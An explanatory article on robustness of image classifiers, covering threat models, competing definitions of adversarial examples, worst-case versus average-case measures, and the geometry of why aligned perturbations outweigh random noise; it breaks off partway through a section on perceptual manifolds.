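# Robustness to Small Input Changes: Adversarial Examples, Noise and How Each Is Measured

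## What it means for a model to be unchanged by small changes in its input

A learned model, such as an image classifier or a spam filter, is robust to small input changes if its answer stays the same, or at least stays right, when its input changes slightly. Many models that score well on ordinary test data lack this property. A network may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after a change too faint for a person to see. It may also fail on photographs with sensor noise, blur or fog, which nobody designed to mislead it.

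Research on these two kinds of failure has separate origins. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial research to work on evading spam filters. Szegedy and colleagues later coined the term *adversarial example* for a correctly classified input that is misclassified after a carefully chosen change, and Biggio and colleagues found the same effect independently. According to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), speech researchers have long worried more about street noise, background chatter and wind than about adversarial audio, and "adversarial robustness" has often come to mean robustness as a whole.

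Liu (2026) writes in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* that researchers often confuse the field's definitions, so some claims look contradictory when they concern different quantities.

### Inputs, perturbations and budgets

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns one label f(x) from a fixed set. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, consists of such images in ten classes, including cats, frogs and trucks. Most classifiers compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal.

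A perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 numbers added to the input x, so that the model receives x + δ. A norm measures the perturbation's size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget ε is the largest size that a test allows. On CIFAR-10, the public leaderboard RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 for ℓ2. The 255 comes from file formats that store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets all 3,072 values move at once by up to eight brightness steps in either direction.

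The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 each allow some perturbations that the other does not. Changing a single value by 0.5 uses exactly the full ℓ2 budget but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

Croce and colleagues take their thresholds, including 8/255, from earlier papers, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same for any change within the threshold. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a more precise rationale for ignoring very small changes: an eight-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier's output should not depend on differences below that precision. That argument is hard to dispute, but it only covers changes smaller than one brightness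 step. Allowing changes of up to eight steps relies on a judgement about how a person would label the changed picture, which has to be tested by experiment.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states the allowed perturbations and what their source knows about the model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe threat models in terms of the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker's goal may be to cause any error or one particular error. For example, the makers of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. The budget limits the attacker's capabilities. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker has the model's full inner workings, to "no-box", where the attacker has no knowledge of the model or direct access to it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler,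 Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that white-box access has become the usual setting for tests because it permits the strongest attacks. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands an uninformed one, but the reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues defend white-box testing with a principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

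A claim of robustness therefore holds only relative to its threat model. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence's designers claim protection against ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, a successful ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 is useful to know about but does not refute the claim. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) extends this caution to comparisons between attacks. The success rate of a backdoor (a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training) and the damage from a printed patch in front of a camera measure different risks, so ranking one percentage against the other makes little sense.

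### The same answer, the right answer, and the right answer for the changed input

Here c(x) is the true label of x, and x′ is the changed input x + δ. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three definitions of a successful adversarial example in the literature and sorted them by what each compares with the model's answer f(x′).

| The perturbation succeeds if | Name | What a tester must know |
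|---|---|---|
| f(x′) ≠ f(x): the answer changed | prediction change | only the model |
| f(x′) ≠ c(x): the answer is wrong for the original input | corrupted instance, or "constant in the ball" | the true label of x |
| f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the answer is wrong for the changed input | error region, or "exact in the ball" | the true label of x′ |

The alternative names come from learning theory, where the "ball" is the set of all inputs within the budget around x. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) maps one set of names to the other.

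All three definitions agree when the model is right about the original input and the perturbation doesn't change the true label. Diochnos and colleagues accept that both conditions can hold in practice, for instance when altered photographs still look the same to people. When either condition fails, the definitions can disagree widely.

A classifier that returns "frog" for every image is perfectly robust under the prediction-change definition, because no perturbation changes its answer. But it is useless, since only one CIFAR-10 test image in ten shows a frog, which makes its accuracy 10% both on clean images and under attack. This is why benchmarks report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, rather than only the share of predictions that stay the same.

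A strict enough demand for invariance produces a model like the frog classifier, which gives every image the same label. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives a short proof. Suppose that a model labels one realistic image "cat" and another "dog", and that the first can morph smoothly into the second through realistic images only. The morph can be divided into steps smaller than ε. If every "cat" answer must survive every change smaller than ε, the model must also label the second image in the chain "cat", then the third, and so on until it labels the dog "cat". The model must therefore either give the same answer along the whole chain or break the rule somewhere. It can follow the rule and still give different answers only where gaps wider than ε separate the classes.

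Letting the guaranteed radius shrink near the decision boundary avoids this problem, but Hornischer finds that version too weak. Typical networks compute continuous functions, so a rule such as "answer *stop sign* if the score exceeds 0.9" has *some* radius of safety around every stop sign it reports, however the network was trained. That radius may be smaller than computer precision. Hornischer sees more promise in a probabilistic version, which requires only that the answer stay the same under random changes with a probability above some threshold. Worst-case testers usually require the fixed radius only around a sample of test images and report what fraction pass. An image near the boundary then counts as a failure but causes no further logical problem.

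A classifier can seem stable because it ignores changes that should alter its answer. In one problem that Diochnos and colleagues analyse, inputs are random strings of 0s and 1s, and both the true rule and the learned rule have the form "answer yes if these particular bits are all 1". Suppose the true rule involves three bits and the learned rule a hundred. The learned classifier then almost always answers "no", and by their formula, changing its answer takes about 50 bit flips on average. But an adversary can cause an error just by setting the three bits of the true rule to 1, which makes the correct answer "yes" while the classifier still answers "no". The error-region definition counts the flips needed to reach a misclassified input, and they bound that number at four.

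The opposite mistake also occurs. Gourdeau and colleagues consider labels that depend on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even, so flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. A classifier that reproduces the true rule exactly therefore fails the corrupted-instance test on *every* input with a budget of one bit, because the test still counts the old label as correct. Under the error-region definition, the same classifier has no adversarial examples. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that a constant function scores best under the corrupted-instance definition once the budget covers the whole input space. That definition then favours the frog classifier again, while the error-region definition still favours the true rule.

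Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default on these grounds, and in principle they seem right. Most experiments nevertheless use the corrupted-instance definition, because a dataset supplies the true label of each original image, but nobody has true labels for the millions of altered images that an attack might try. Liu separates *irrelevant* perturbations, which leave the true class unchanged, from *relevant* ones, which change it. Experimenters use small budgets to try to keep every perturbation irrelevant. If they succeed, the corrupted-instance and error-region scores are equal.

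Liu also shows how invariance and correctness combine. Take two equally common labels and one specified perturbation, and suppose that it flips right and wrong answers at the same rate. Let A be the clean accuracy and S the share of answers that stay the same. An answer on a perturbed input is right if it was right and stayed, or was wrong and flipped:

$$\text{accuracy on perturbed inputs} = A\,S + (1-A)(1-S)$$

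With A = 0.95 and S = 0.90, this gives 0.86. Both factors matter equally, and measuring one does not reveal a shortfall in the other. Under this formula, if the perturbation flips more than half of all answers, a more accurate model does worse on perturbed inputs because it has more right answers to lose.

### Worst case and average case

A test must also settle which perturbations count, and how. Let D be the distribution from which the test draws pairs of an input x and its correct label y. The worst-case measure is

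$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\, f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

The average-case measure needs a distribution Q over perturbations in place of a budget:

$$\text{average-case accuracy}(Q) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D,\ \delta\sim Q}\big[\, f(x+\delta)=y \,\big]$$

Suppose a model classifies an image correctly under 99% of the perturbations that Q produces. The image contributes 0.99 to the average-case accuracy, but it contributes 0 to the robust accuracy if even one of the failing perturbations is within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed average-case accuracy if all of Q's perturbations are within the budget, but if some are larger, as real fog and blur usually are, either accuracy can be the higher one.

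An image's probabilistic robustness is the probability that the model's answer stays right under a random δ. Testers estimate it by sampling. Corruptions such as fog or JPEG compression can be awkward to write as an added δ, so Hendrycks and Dietterich replace x + δ with a function applied to the whole image and average over a set of such functions. They call the resulting accuracy corruption robustness. They also define a second average, the probability that a mild random change leaves the answer the same, whether right or wrong. A robustness measure can therefore test either invariance or correctness, and either the worst case or the average, and all four combinations occur in published work.

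Two relatives of the worst-case formula appear throughout the literature. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replace "right or wrong" with a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, because training methods need something smoother than a yes-or-no score. With θ for the model's adjustable parameters and 𝒮 for the set of allowed perturbations, they seek the θ that minimises

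$$\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation over θ trains a robust model. Carlini and colleagues set out the other related formulation, which drops the budget and measures the mean or median distance from each input to its nearest adversarial example.

In Mądry's formula, the maximum is inside the average, so each image gets the perturbation that is worst for it. Hendrycks and Dietterich print a common version of the worst case with the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, this version uses one δ for every image, which makes the adversary far weaker. Their text makes the usual contrast between average and worst case, and most researchers mean the per-image version, whichever formula they print.

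The two measures also differ in how much computation they need. Carlini and colleagues remark that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average. Sampling can't establish that a model is unchanged for every δ, because there are far too many to try, and the exact answer is usually infeasible to compute for realistic networks. Attacks give an upper bound on worst-case robustness, since a better attack may always be found, and mathematical guarantees give a lower bound.

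### Where the perturbation comes from

Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, distinguish adversarial from non-adversarial robustness by intent. Adversarial robustness concerns changes meant to mislead a model, while non-adversarial robustness concerns changes that arise without malice, such as sensor noise, compression, lighting and weather. Intent matters for measurement only because it affects which changes the model faces.

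A white-box adversary inspects both the model f and the input x before choosing δ, so the perturbation depends on both, whereas fog does not depend on a network's weights. Liu similarly observes that an adversary's perturbation will probably vary with the input under attack, while the form of environmental noise probably will not. Researchers can estimate how often different kinds of noise occur by measuring cameras or counting foggy days, so an average over them is meaningful. Adversarial perturbations have no fixed frequencies of that kind, because the adversary searches for inputs on which the model fails, however rare those inputs are in nature.

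Changes from these sources often differ in size as well. Croce and colleagues point out that common corruptions are perceptible, unlike small-norm adversarial perturbations. Heavy blur changes an image by far more than the 8/255 budget allows, yet a person can often still name the object in it.

The worst case is still relevant where no attacker exists. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that fails once in a billion random trials with one that never fails. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference. A deliberate search may find the failure directly, and if a strong search finds nothing, that is good evidence against accidental failures too. Finding a failure by search is weaker evidence that it will happen by accident, because its chance of arising without a search may be negligible.

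### A linear classifier, worked through

Take a classifier with two labels that multiplies each of the 3,072 input values by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. It returns "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let some image have a score of 0.5, comfortably on the cat side. (Assume that its values sit far enough from 0 and 1 to leave room for changes in both directions.)

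An adversary who knows the weights lowers each value with a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value with a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of these changes pushes the score down by 0.01 × 8/255, about 0.00031. There are 3,072 of them:

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

The score falls from 0.5 to about −0.46, and the answer becomes "dog".

Now keep the size of each change and choose its direction by tossing a coin. The 3,072 small pushes mostly cancel. Their sum has an average of zero and a typical size, or standard deviation, that grows only with the square root of their number:

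$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

The score now typically lands between 0.48 and 0.52. The answer would flip only if the coin tosses landed nearly 29 standard deviations from their mean, which in practice never happens. The two perturbations have the same ℓ∞ size and ℓ2 length, but the aligned one moves the score about 55 times as far. This ratio is the square root of the number of input values, so it grows with the size of the image.

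Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in general, for n inputs with average absolute weight m, the aligned change moves the score by εmn, while zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero. They also tested this on a real linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images with aligned perturbations of ε = 0.25. This ε is far larger than 8/255, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the altered versions easily.

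The toy classifier's robustness also depends heavily on the threat model. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the adversary can move the score by at most 0.48, which is too little to change the classification, but a budget of 5/255 is enough. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the adversary can move the score by at most about 0.28, so the classification stays the same. This image counts as a failure under RobustBench's standard ℓ∞ setting and as a success under its standard ℓ2 setting.

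Deep networks are not linear, so conclusions from the linear example may not carry over to them. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same mechanism to explain their weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise by computing exactly how a network's output varies along straight lines from an input. It reports substantial non-linearity even within small perturbations, and more in the adversarial direction than in random ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats the linear account as the first of several competing theories. Many small changes can still add up when they are aligned with the model and cancel when they are not, but this does not establish whether such simple alignment is the main reason deep networks fail.

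### The wider meaning of robustness

Outside research on small input changes, "robust" has a broader meaning. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), whose analysis Hornischer quotes, define robustness as "the relative stability of a robustness target" under specific interventions on a modifier. The target is what should stay stable when the modifier changes. A complete robustness claim also includes which changes count and how much the target may vary.

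The narrow notion of robustness fits this scheme. For a single image, the target is the model's answer, the modifier is the list of input values, and only changes within the budget count. The worst-case definition allows no wrong answers, while the average-case definition allows a stated share. Other choices of target and modifier give other kinds of robustness, and a model can have one kind without the rest.

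The narrow notion excludes some changes that people barely notice. Shifting a picture one pixel to the left makes almost no difference to a viewer, but along a sharp edge it can change individual values from near 0 to near 1, far outside any usual ℓ∞ budget. Small rotations have the same effect. Croce and colleagues therefore call small-norm robustness necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues go further and hold that a model that fails against small-norm perturbations will almost certainly also fail in more realistic threat models. That is plausible when the threat is an attacker, who can usually find other methods. It does not hold for accidental changes, since the linear classifier is easily defeated by an informed adversary but not by random noise of the same size.

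The definition doesn't cover larger changes in the data. Hornischer's examples include a medical model trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used in many, and a classifier that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them, and so fails on a cow photographed somewhere else. The photographs with and without grass differ by more than a small δ, so a classifier with perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 could still fail on the second. The model can also cause the change. Once a bank uses predictions to grant loans, some applicants adjust their details to suit the model, and applicants no longer resemble the people in its training data.

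## Theory: why a chosen change is far more damaging than a random one

The factor of 55 between aligned and random changes in the linear example also applies to any flat decision boundary and, roughly, to boundaries that curve gently enough. It explains why random noise is so weak. Theorists still disagree about why trained networks put a boundary so close to ordinary images, which is a separate and harder question.

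### The square-root gap for a flat boundary

Write a linear classifier's score as s(x) = w·x + b, with w·x for the weighted sum of the n input values and b for the constant. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and for a given ℓ2 length this is largest when δ points along the list of weights, w. The shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero, where the answer switches, therefore has length

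$$r=\frac{|s(x)|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}$$

Now pick a direction at random, a vector v of length 1, and move along it, forwards or backwards, until the answer switches. Moving a distance t changes the score by t(w·v), which depends only on c, the component of v that lies along w. The n squared components of v add up to 1, and a random direction favours none of them, so each averages 1/n. The component c therefore has a typical size of 1/√n, and

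$$t=\frac{r}{|c|}\approx\sqrt{n}\;r$$

The factor is 388 for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes).

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) drew this distinction for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) then added explicit constants in *Robustness of classifiers*, but these are loose for a single random direction. For two classes, their theorem guarantees only that t lies between about 0.3 and 33 times √n r for at least 70% of directions. Some of that width is unavoidable, since a direction nearly parallel to the boundary needs a very large step to cross it.

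They also studied an adversary who can search for the best perturbation, but only among combinations of m randomly chosen directions. The required length is about √(n/m) times r. Setting m = 1 gives random noise, and m = n gives the unrestricted adversary. Because of the square root, even an adversary confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one, which may still be too faint to see.

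### When the boundary curves

Deep networks have curved boundaries, and random noise must be √n times as large as the smallest harmful change, of length r, to cross them. The boundary can bend over that longer distance. Across a sideways distance L, a surface with radius of curvature R departs from its flat tangent by about L²/(2R). Setting L = √n r gives a departure of nr²/(2R), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than nr/2.

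Fawzi and colleagues (2016) turn this into a theorem. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays inside one class's region, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller ball. R is the smallest radius found anywhere along the boundary, and the curvature κ is 1/R. Their condition is

$$\kappa\, r \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{n}$$

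where ζ is at least 1, depends on m and on the confidence required, and approaches 1 as m grows. If the condition holds for every class whose boundary is near enough to matter, the linear result survives with slightly wider constants: 0.875 times the old lower limit and 1.45 times the old upper one.

The condition is severe. For CIFAR-10, with a boundary at distance r = 0.1 and a single random direction, the radius R must be at least 5 × 3,072 × 0.1 = 1,536 even with ζ = 1, while the longest diagonal of the space of possible images is about 55. A boundary that meets the condition is therefore practically flat across all of image space. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a network might show the square-root ratio without meeting it.

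To find out, they measured both distances on 1,000 random images for each of four networks: one small network each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and two larger ones for ImageNet. The measured ratio divided by the predicted √(n/m) averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 in every test, though individual digits varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.34 when m was 1% of n. The tests went no lower than 1%, about 31 directions for CIFAR-10, so they leave out the case of a single random direction, where curvature could affect the result most. Because the curvature κ is too hard to estimate in so many dimensions, they drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary instead. These looked flat except where three classes meet, but a slice can miss a sharp bend in another direction.

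A later paper, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018), extended the analysis to other kinds of noise and again reported accurate predictions for deep image classifiers. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) reported that the average perturbation needed to fool two well-known ImageNet networks was a hundredth of the length of a typical image. By the square-root rule, random noise would have to be about four times as long as the image to fool them.

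### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Conversely, if a model sometimes fails under random noise, we can work out how near its closest error must be. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) does this for Gaussian noise, which adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ to every input value.

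Suppose that the boundary is flat and lies at distance r. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. An error occurs when it exceeds r. With Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, the error rate is μ = Φ(−r/σ). Solving for r gives

$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

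Their example takes σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The length of typical noise, σ√n, does depend on the number of inputs n, and is 5.54 for CIFAR-10. A model that fails on one in a hundred noisy images at distance 5.54 therefore has an error more than twenty times closer. With only three inputs, typical noise would have length 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

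The formula also implies that a flat boundary is more than 0.5 away, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, only if the error rate in noise of scale 0.1 is below Φ(−5), about three in ten million. Image classifiers have far higher error rates. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of scale 0.15 still misclassified 22.5% of noisy test images.

To test the formula on real networks, the researchers found the noise scale that produces a 1% error rate for each test image. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps in whichever direction most increases the loss. The networks included some trained normally, some trained on noisy images and, for CIFAR-10, one trained adversarially. Most of the plotted points lay close to the line for a linear model. The adversarially trained network deviated most,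 and its nearest errors were further from the test images than the line predicts.

However, each plotted point is a median over 50 images, and single images fit less well. For one CIFAR-10 picture, the flat-boundary prediction was 0.081, but the attack found an error at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, Ford and colleagues counted how often noise made an ImageNet network label it "miniature poodle". The prediction for that boundary was 0.246, and the attack found a poodle error at 0.189, but an attack that could target any class found an error at 0.024. The formula is good for estimating the scale of the distance, but it doesn't replace running the attack.

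The adversarially trained MNIST model from Mądry and colleagues was an exception to this pattern. It withstands small ℓ∞ changes, but under Gaussian noise of scale 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. When a fifth of the pixels had "pepper" noise, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. Ford and colleagues explain that the model seems to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as black or white. If the cut-off is 0.5, a black pixel can rise by 0.4 without any effect, but Gaussian noise of scale 0.3 pushes about one black pixel in twenty past the cut-off. Such a model is far from linear, and it shows that robustness to small changes can grow without any improvement in robustness to noise. The link between the two held for most networks in the study, but it may not hold for others.

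### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

Ford and colleagues also give a result that needs no assumption about the model. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how fast a region grows when one adds every point within some distance of it. In the older, planar version, a disc has the shortest edge among shapes of equal area. For Gaussian noise, the slowest-growing region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

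Let E be the set of inputs on which the model errs, and let μ, below one half, be the probability that a noisy copy of the image x falls in E. The inequality states that

$$\Pr\big[\text{a noisy copy lies within } \varepsilon \text{ of } E\big]\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

Setting ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side Φ(0), which is one half. So at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of E. The linear formula gave the same expression for the distance from the *clean* image to the nearest error, but here it is an upper bound on the median distance from the *noisy* copies.

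A constructed example shows how much those two distances can differ. Suppose a model fails on exactly the 1% of noisy copies furthest from x, again with σ = 0.1 and 3,072 inputs. The length of the noise varies little, with a median of about 5.54 and the top 1% starting at about 5.71. Half of the noisy copies are therefore within 0.17 of an error, which is inside the theorem's limit of 0.23. But the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, so no ordinary attack would find one.

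Ford and colleagues are therefore right that errors in noise logically imply small adversarial perturbations of noisy images. For clean images, the step depends on the boundary being roughly flat, which their plots support and the MNIST model contradicts. They did find the five networks that they tested close to the theoretical limit on noisy images. None of the five had much room to move its errors further from noisy inputs without also making fewer of them. (Randomised smoothing, a way of certifying robustness, puts the same link between noise and distance to constructive use.)

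### Arguments that no classifier can escape

If small error regions come close to most noisy images, perhaps they come close to most natural images too. In many high-dimensional spaces, expanding a modest region by a small distance covers nearly the whole space, a phenomenon called concentration of measure. Several theorems from 2018 use it to show that every classifier must be vulnerable if the data have a certain form.

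Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied data simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in n dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the model must classify it by sphere. They proved that if a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With 500 dimensions and 1% errors, this expression is about 0.10, while two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

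A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, but an attack that stayed on the inner sphere, where the true label cannot change, found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Across 60 networks of three designs, the measured distances were always close to the largest possible for the network's error rate, so the only way to increase the distance to errors on this dataset is to reduce the error rate.

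A classifier can separate the spheres with no errors at all. One of the three designs, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned a perfect solution from unlimited training data. With a million training points it made no errors on 20 million random samples, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect boundary requires. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to build a nearly perfect robust classifier, from a modest number of points. Two random points on a sphere of radius R are almost always about R√2 apart, so the distances between points can be used to tell which sphere they are on. Vulnerability on the spheres comes from imperfect learning, and better methods can remove it.

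Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved closer to real images by letting the data fill the cube in which every value lies between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random member of that class is either misclassified already or within ℓ2 distance ε of an error, with probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

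Here U is the highest density of the class, on a scale where data spread evenly over the cube have density 1. If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U is 2, and at least 87% of the images in one class are within 0.5 of an error, whatever the training method.

The formula's result depends heavily on U. Suppose instead that a class uses only half the range of each of the 3,072 values, which is still far more spread out than photographs of cats. U is then 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula gives a negative number, and so no information, until ε passes 18. Shafahi and colleagues state their assumption about U and conclude that the distribution of the data, rather than the number of dimensions, is the main cause of vulnerability.

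Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid the assumption of spread-out data. They suppose that a smooth function turns a list of k random normal numbers into an image, as many image generators do, and that moving the list by a distance of 1 moves the image by at most L. If no class makes up more than half of the images, then at least 83% of images are within 2L of one that the classifier labels differently. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of about √k. With L = 1 and k = 10,000, a change of about 2% of a typical image's length is therefore enough to change the label of at least 83% of images.

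The theorem covers any classifier, including people. Fawzi and colleagues (2018) accept that if human vision is robust to small changes, then no smooth function of many random numbers can describe natural images. They also count any change in the prediction as a success for the attack. Because the perturbed image is also realistic, its true label may in principle have changed too, so even a perfect classifier counts as vulnerable. I read the theorem more as a constraint on what natural images can be like than as a limit on classifiers.

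Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, state the objection to all these results precisely. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also prove a converse, that a robust classifier does exist if every class is concentrated in this way and the regions are far enough apart. One of their examples uses the same kind of sphere that Shafahi and colleagues analysed. They concentrate one class around a single point, which makes its density unbounded, so the impossibility bound no longer rules anything out. A simple flat boundary then separates the classes robustly. These results don't refute the earlier theorems, whose assumptions the example breaks, and they don't show how to find the robust classifier.

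Measurement can partly answer whether photographs meet the assumptions. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. A trained network misclassified 0.7% of the digits, and its errors lay at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the data would therefore allow errors to be about five times further away than they are.

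*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) developed a general method for estimating concentration and found that, in most settings, the best models were far less robust than the limit set by the data. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, improved the estimates by searching for the half-space whose expansion contains the fewest images. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, concentration would still permit robust accuracy above 93%.

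That figure describes a region where errors could occur, but nobody has built a classifier that errs there. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) notes that real classifiers tend to err on images whose correct label is uncertain, which is one reason for caution. When the estimate allows only error regions of that kind, the limit is lower in every setting. Concentration may therefore explain somewhat more than Prescott and colleagues suggest, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation for photographs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) agrees.

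### Why the boundary lies so close

The square-root rule gives how much further than the distance r random noise must go, but it does not explain why r is small. There are several proposed explanations.

Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that networks are locally linear. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli question this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a preprint of March 2026. If a network were linear near an image, the best direction for an attack would be the same at every point there, and one large step would work as well as many small ones. However, attacks that take many steps do considerably better. This is evidence against linear *scores*. It counts less against the results of Fawzi and colleagues (2016), which need only a flat *boundary*, because a network's scores can rise and fall unevenly on either side of a flat boundary.

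In a second account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot perceive. A network trained only for accuracy tends to use these patterns because they improve its predictions, and an adversary can alter them with a change that people don't notice.

Fawzi and colleagues (2017) had already given a simple example of such a cue. One class consists of images with a vertical stripe and the other of images with a horizontal stripe. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier can achieve perfect accuracy from brightness alone, but subtracting slightly more than a from every pixel of a vertical-stripe image reverses its answer while leaving the stripe clearly visible. A classifier that used the stripe would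 be just as accurate on clean images, so clean accuracy can't distinguish the two, but an adversary would have to redraw the stripe to fool it.

The MNIST measurements show how much the choice of cue can matter. Gilmer and colleagues compared their sturdy half-space, which runs across the direction in which the digits vary most, with one that runs across a direction in which they hardly vary. The second contained 0.01% of the digits, a hundredth as many as the first, yet its average distance from them was 0.084 instead of about 6.5. A boundary that relies on a low-variance direction lies close to all the data. This fits well with both the fragile-features account and the proposal of Tanay and Griffin (2016) that boundaries tilt towards the data along such directions. The geometric and feature-based accounts largely complement each other here, because the cues that a network uses determine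 where its boundary lies, and the dimension determines how well the network withstands noise given that boundary.

Salvatore and colleagues object that fragile cues alone would not explain their finding that robust networks differ from ordinary ones in the whole set of inputs they accept.

### The set of inputs that a network accepts

For each class, Salvatore and colleagues consider every possible input to which the network assigns that class with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they start from an image of pure random noise and adjust it step by step until the confidence passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples spread into, using the participation ratio:

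$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λ_j is the variance of the samples along the j-th of their principal directions. If the variance is equal in 20 directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is 20.

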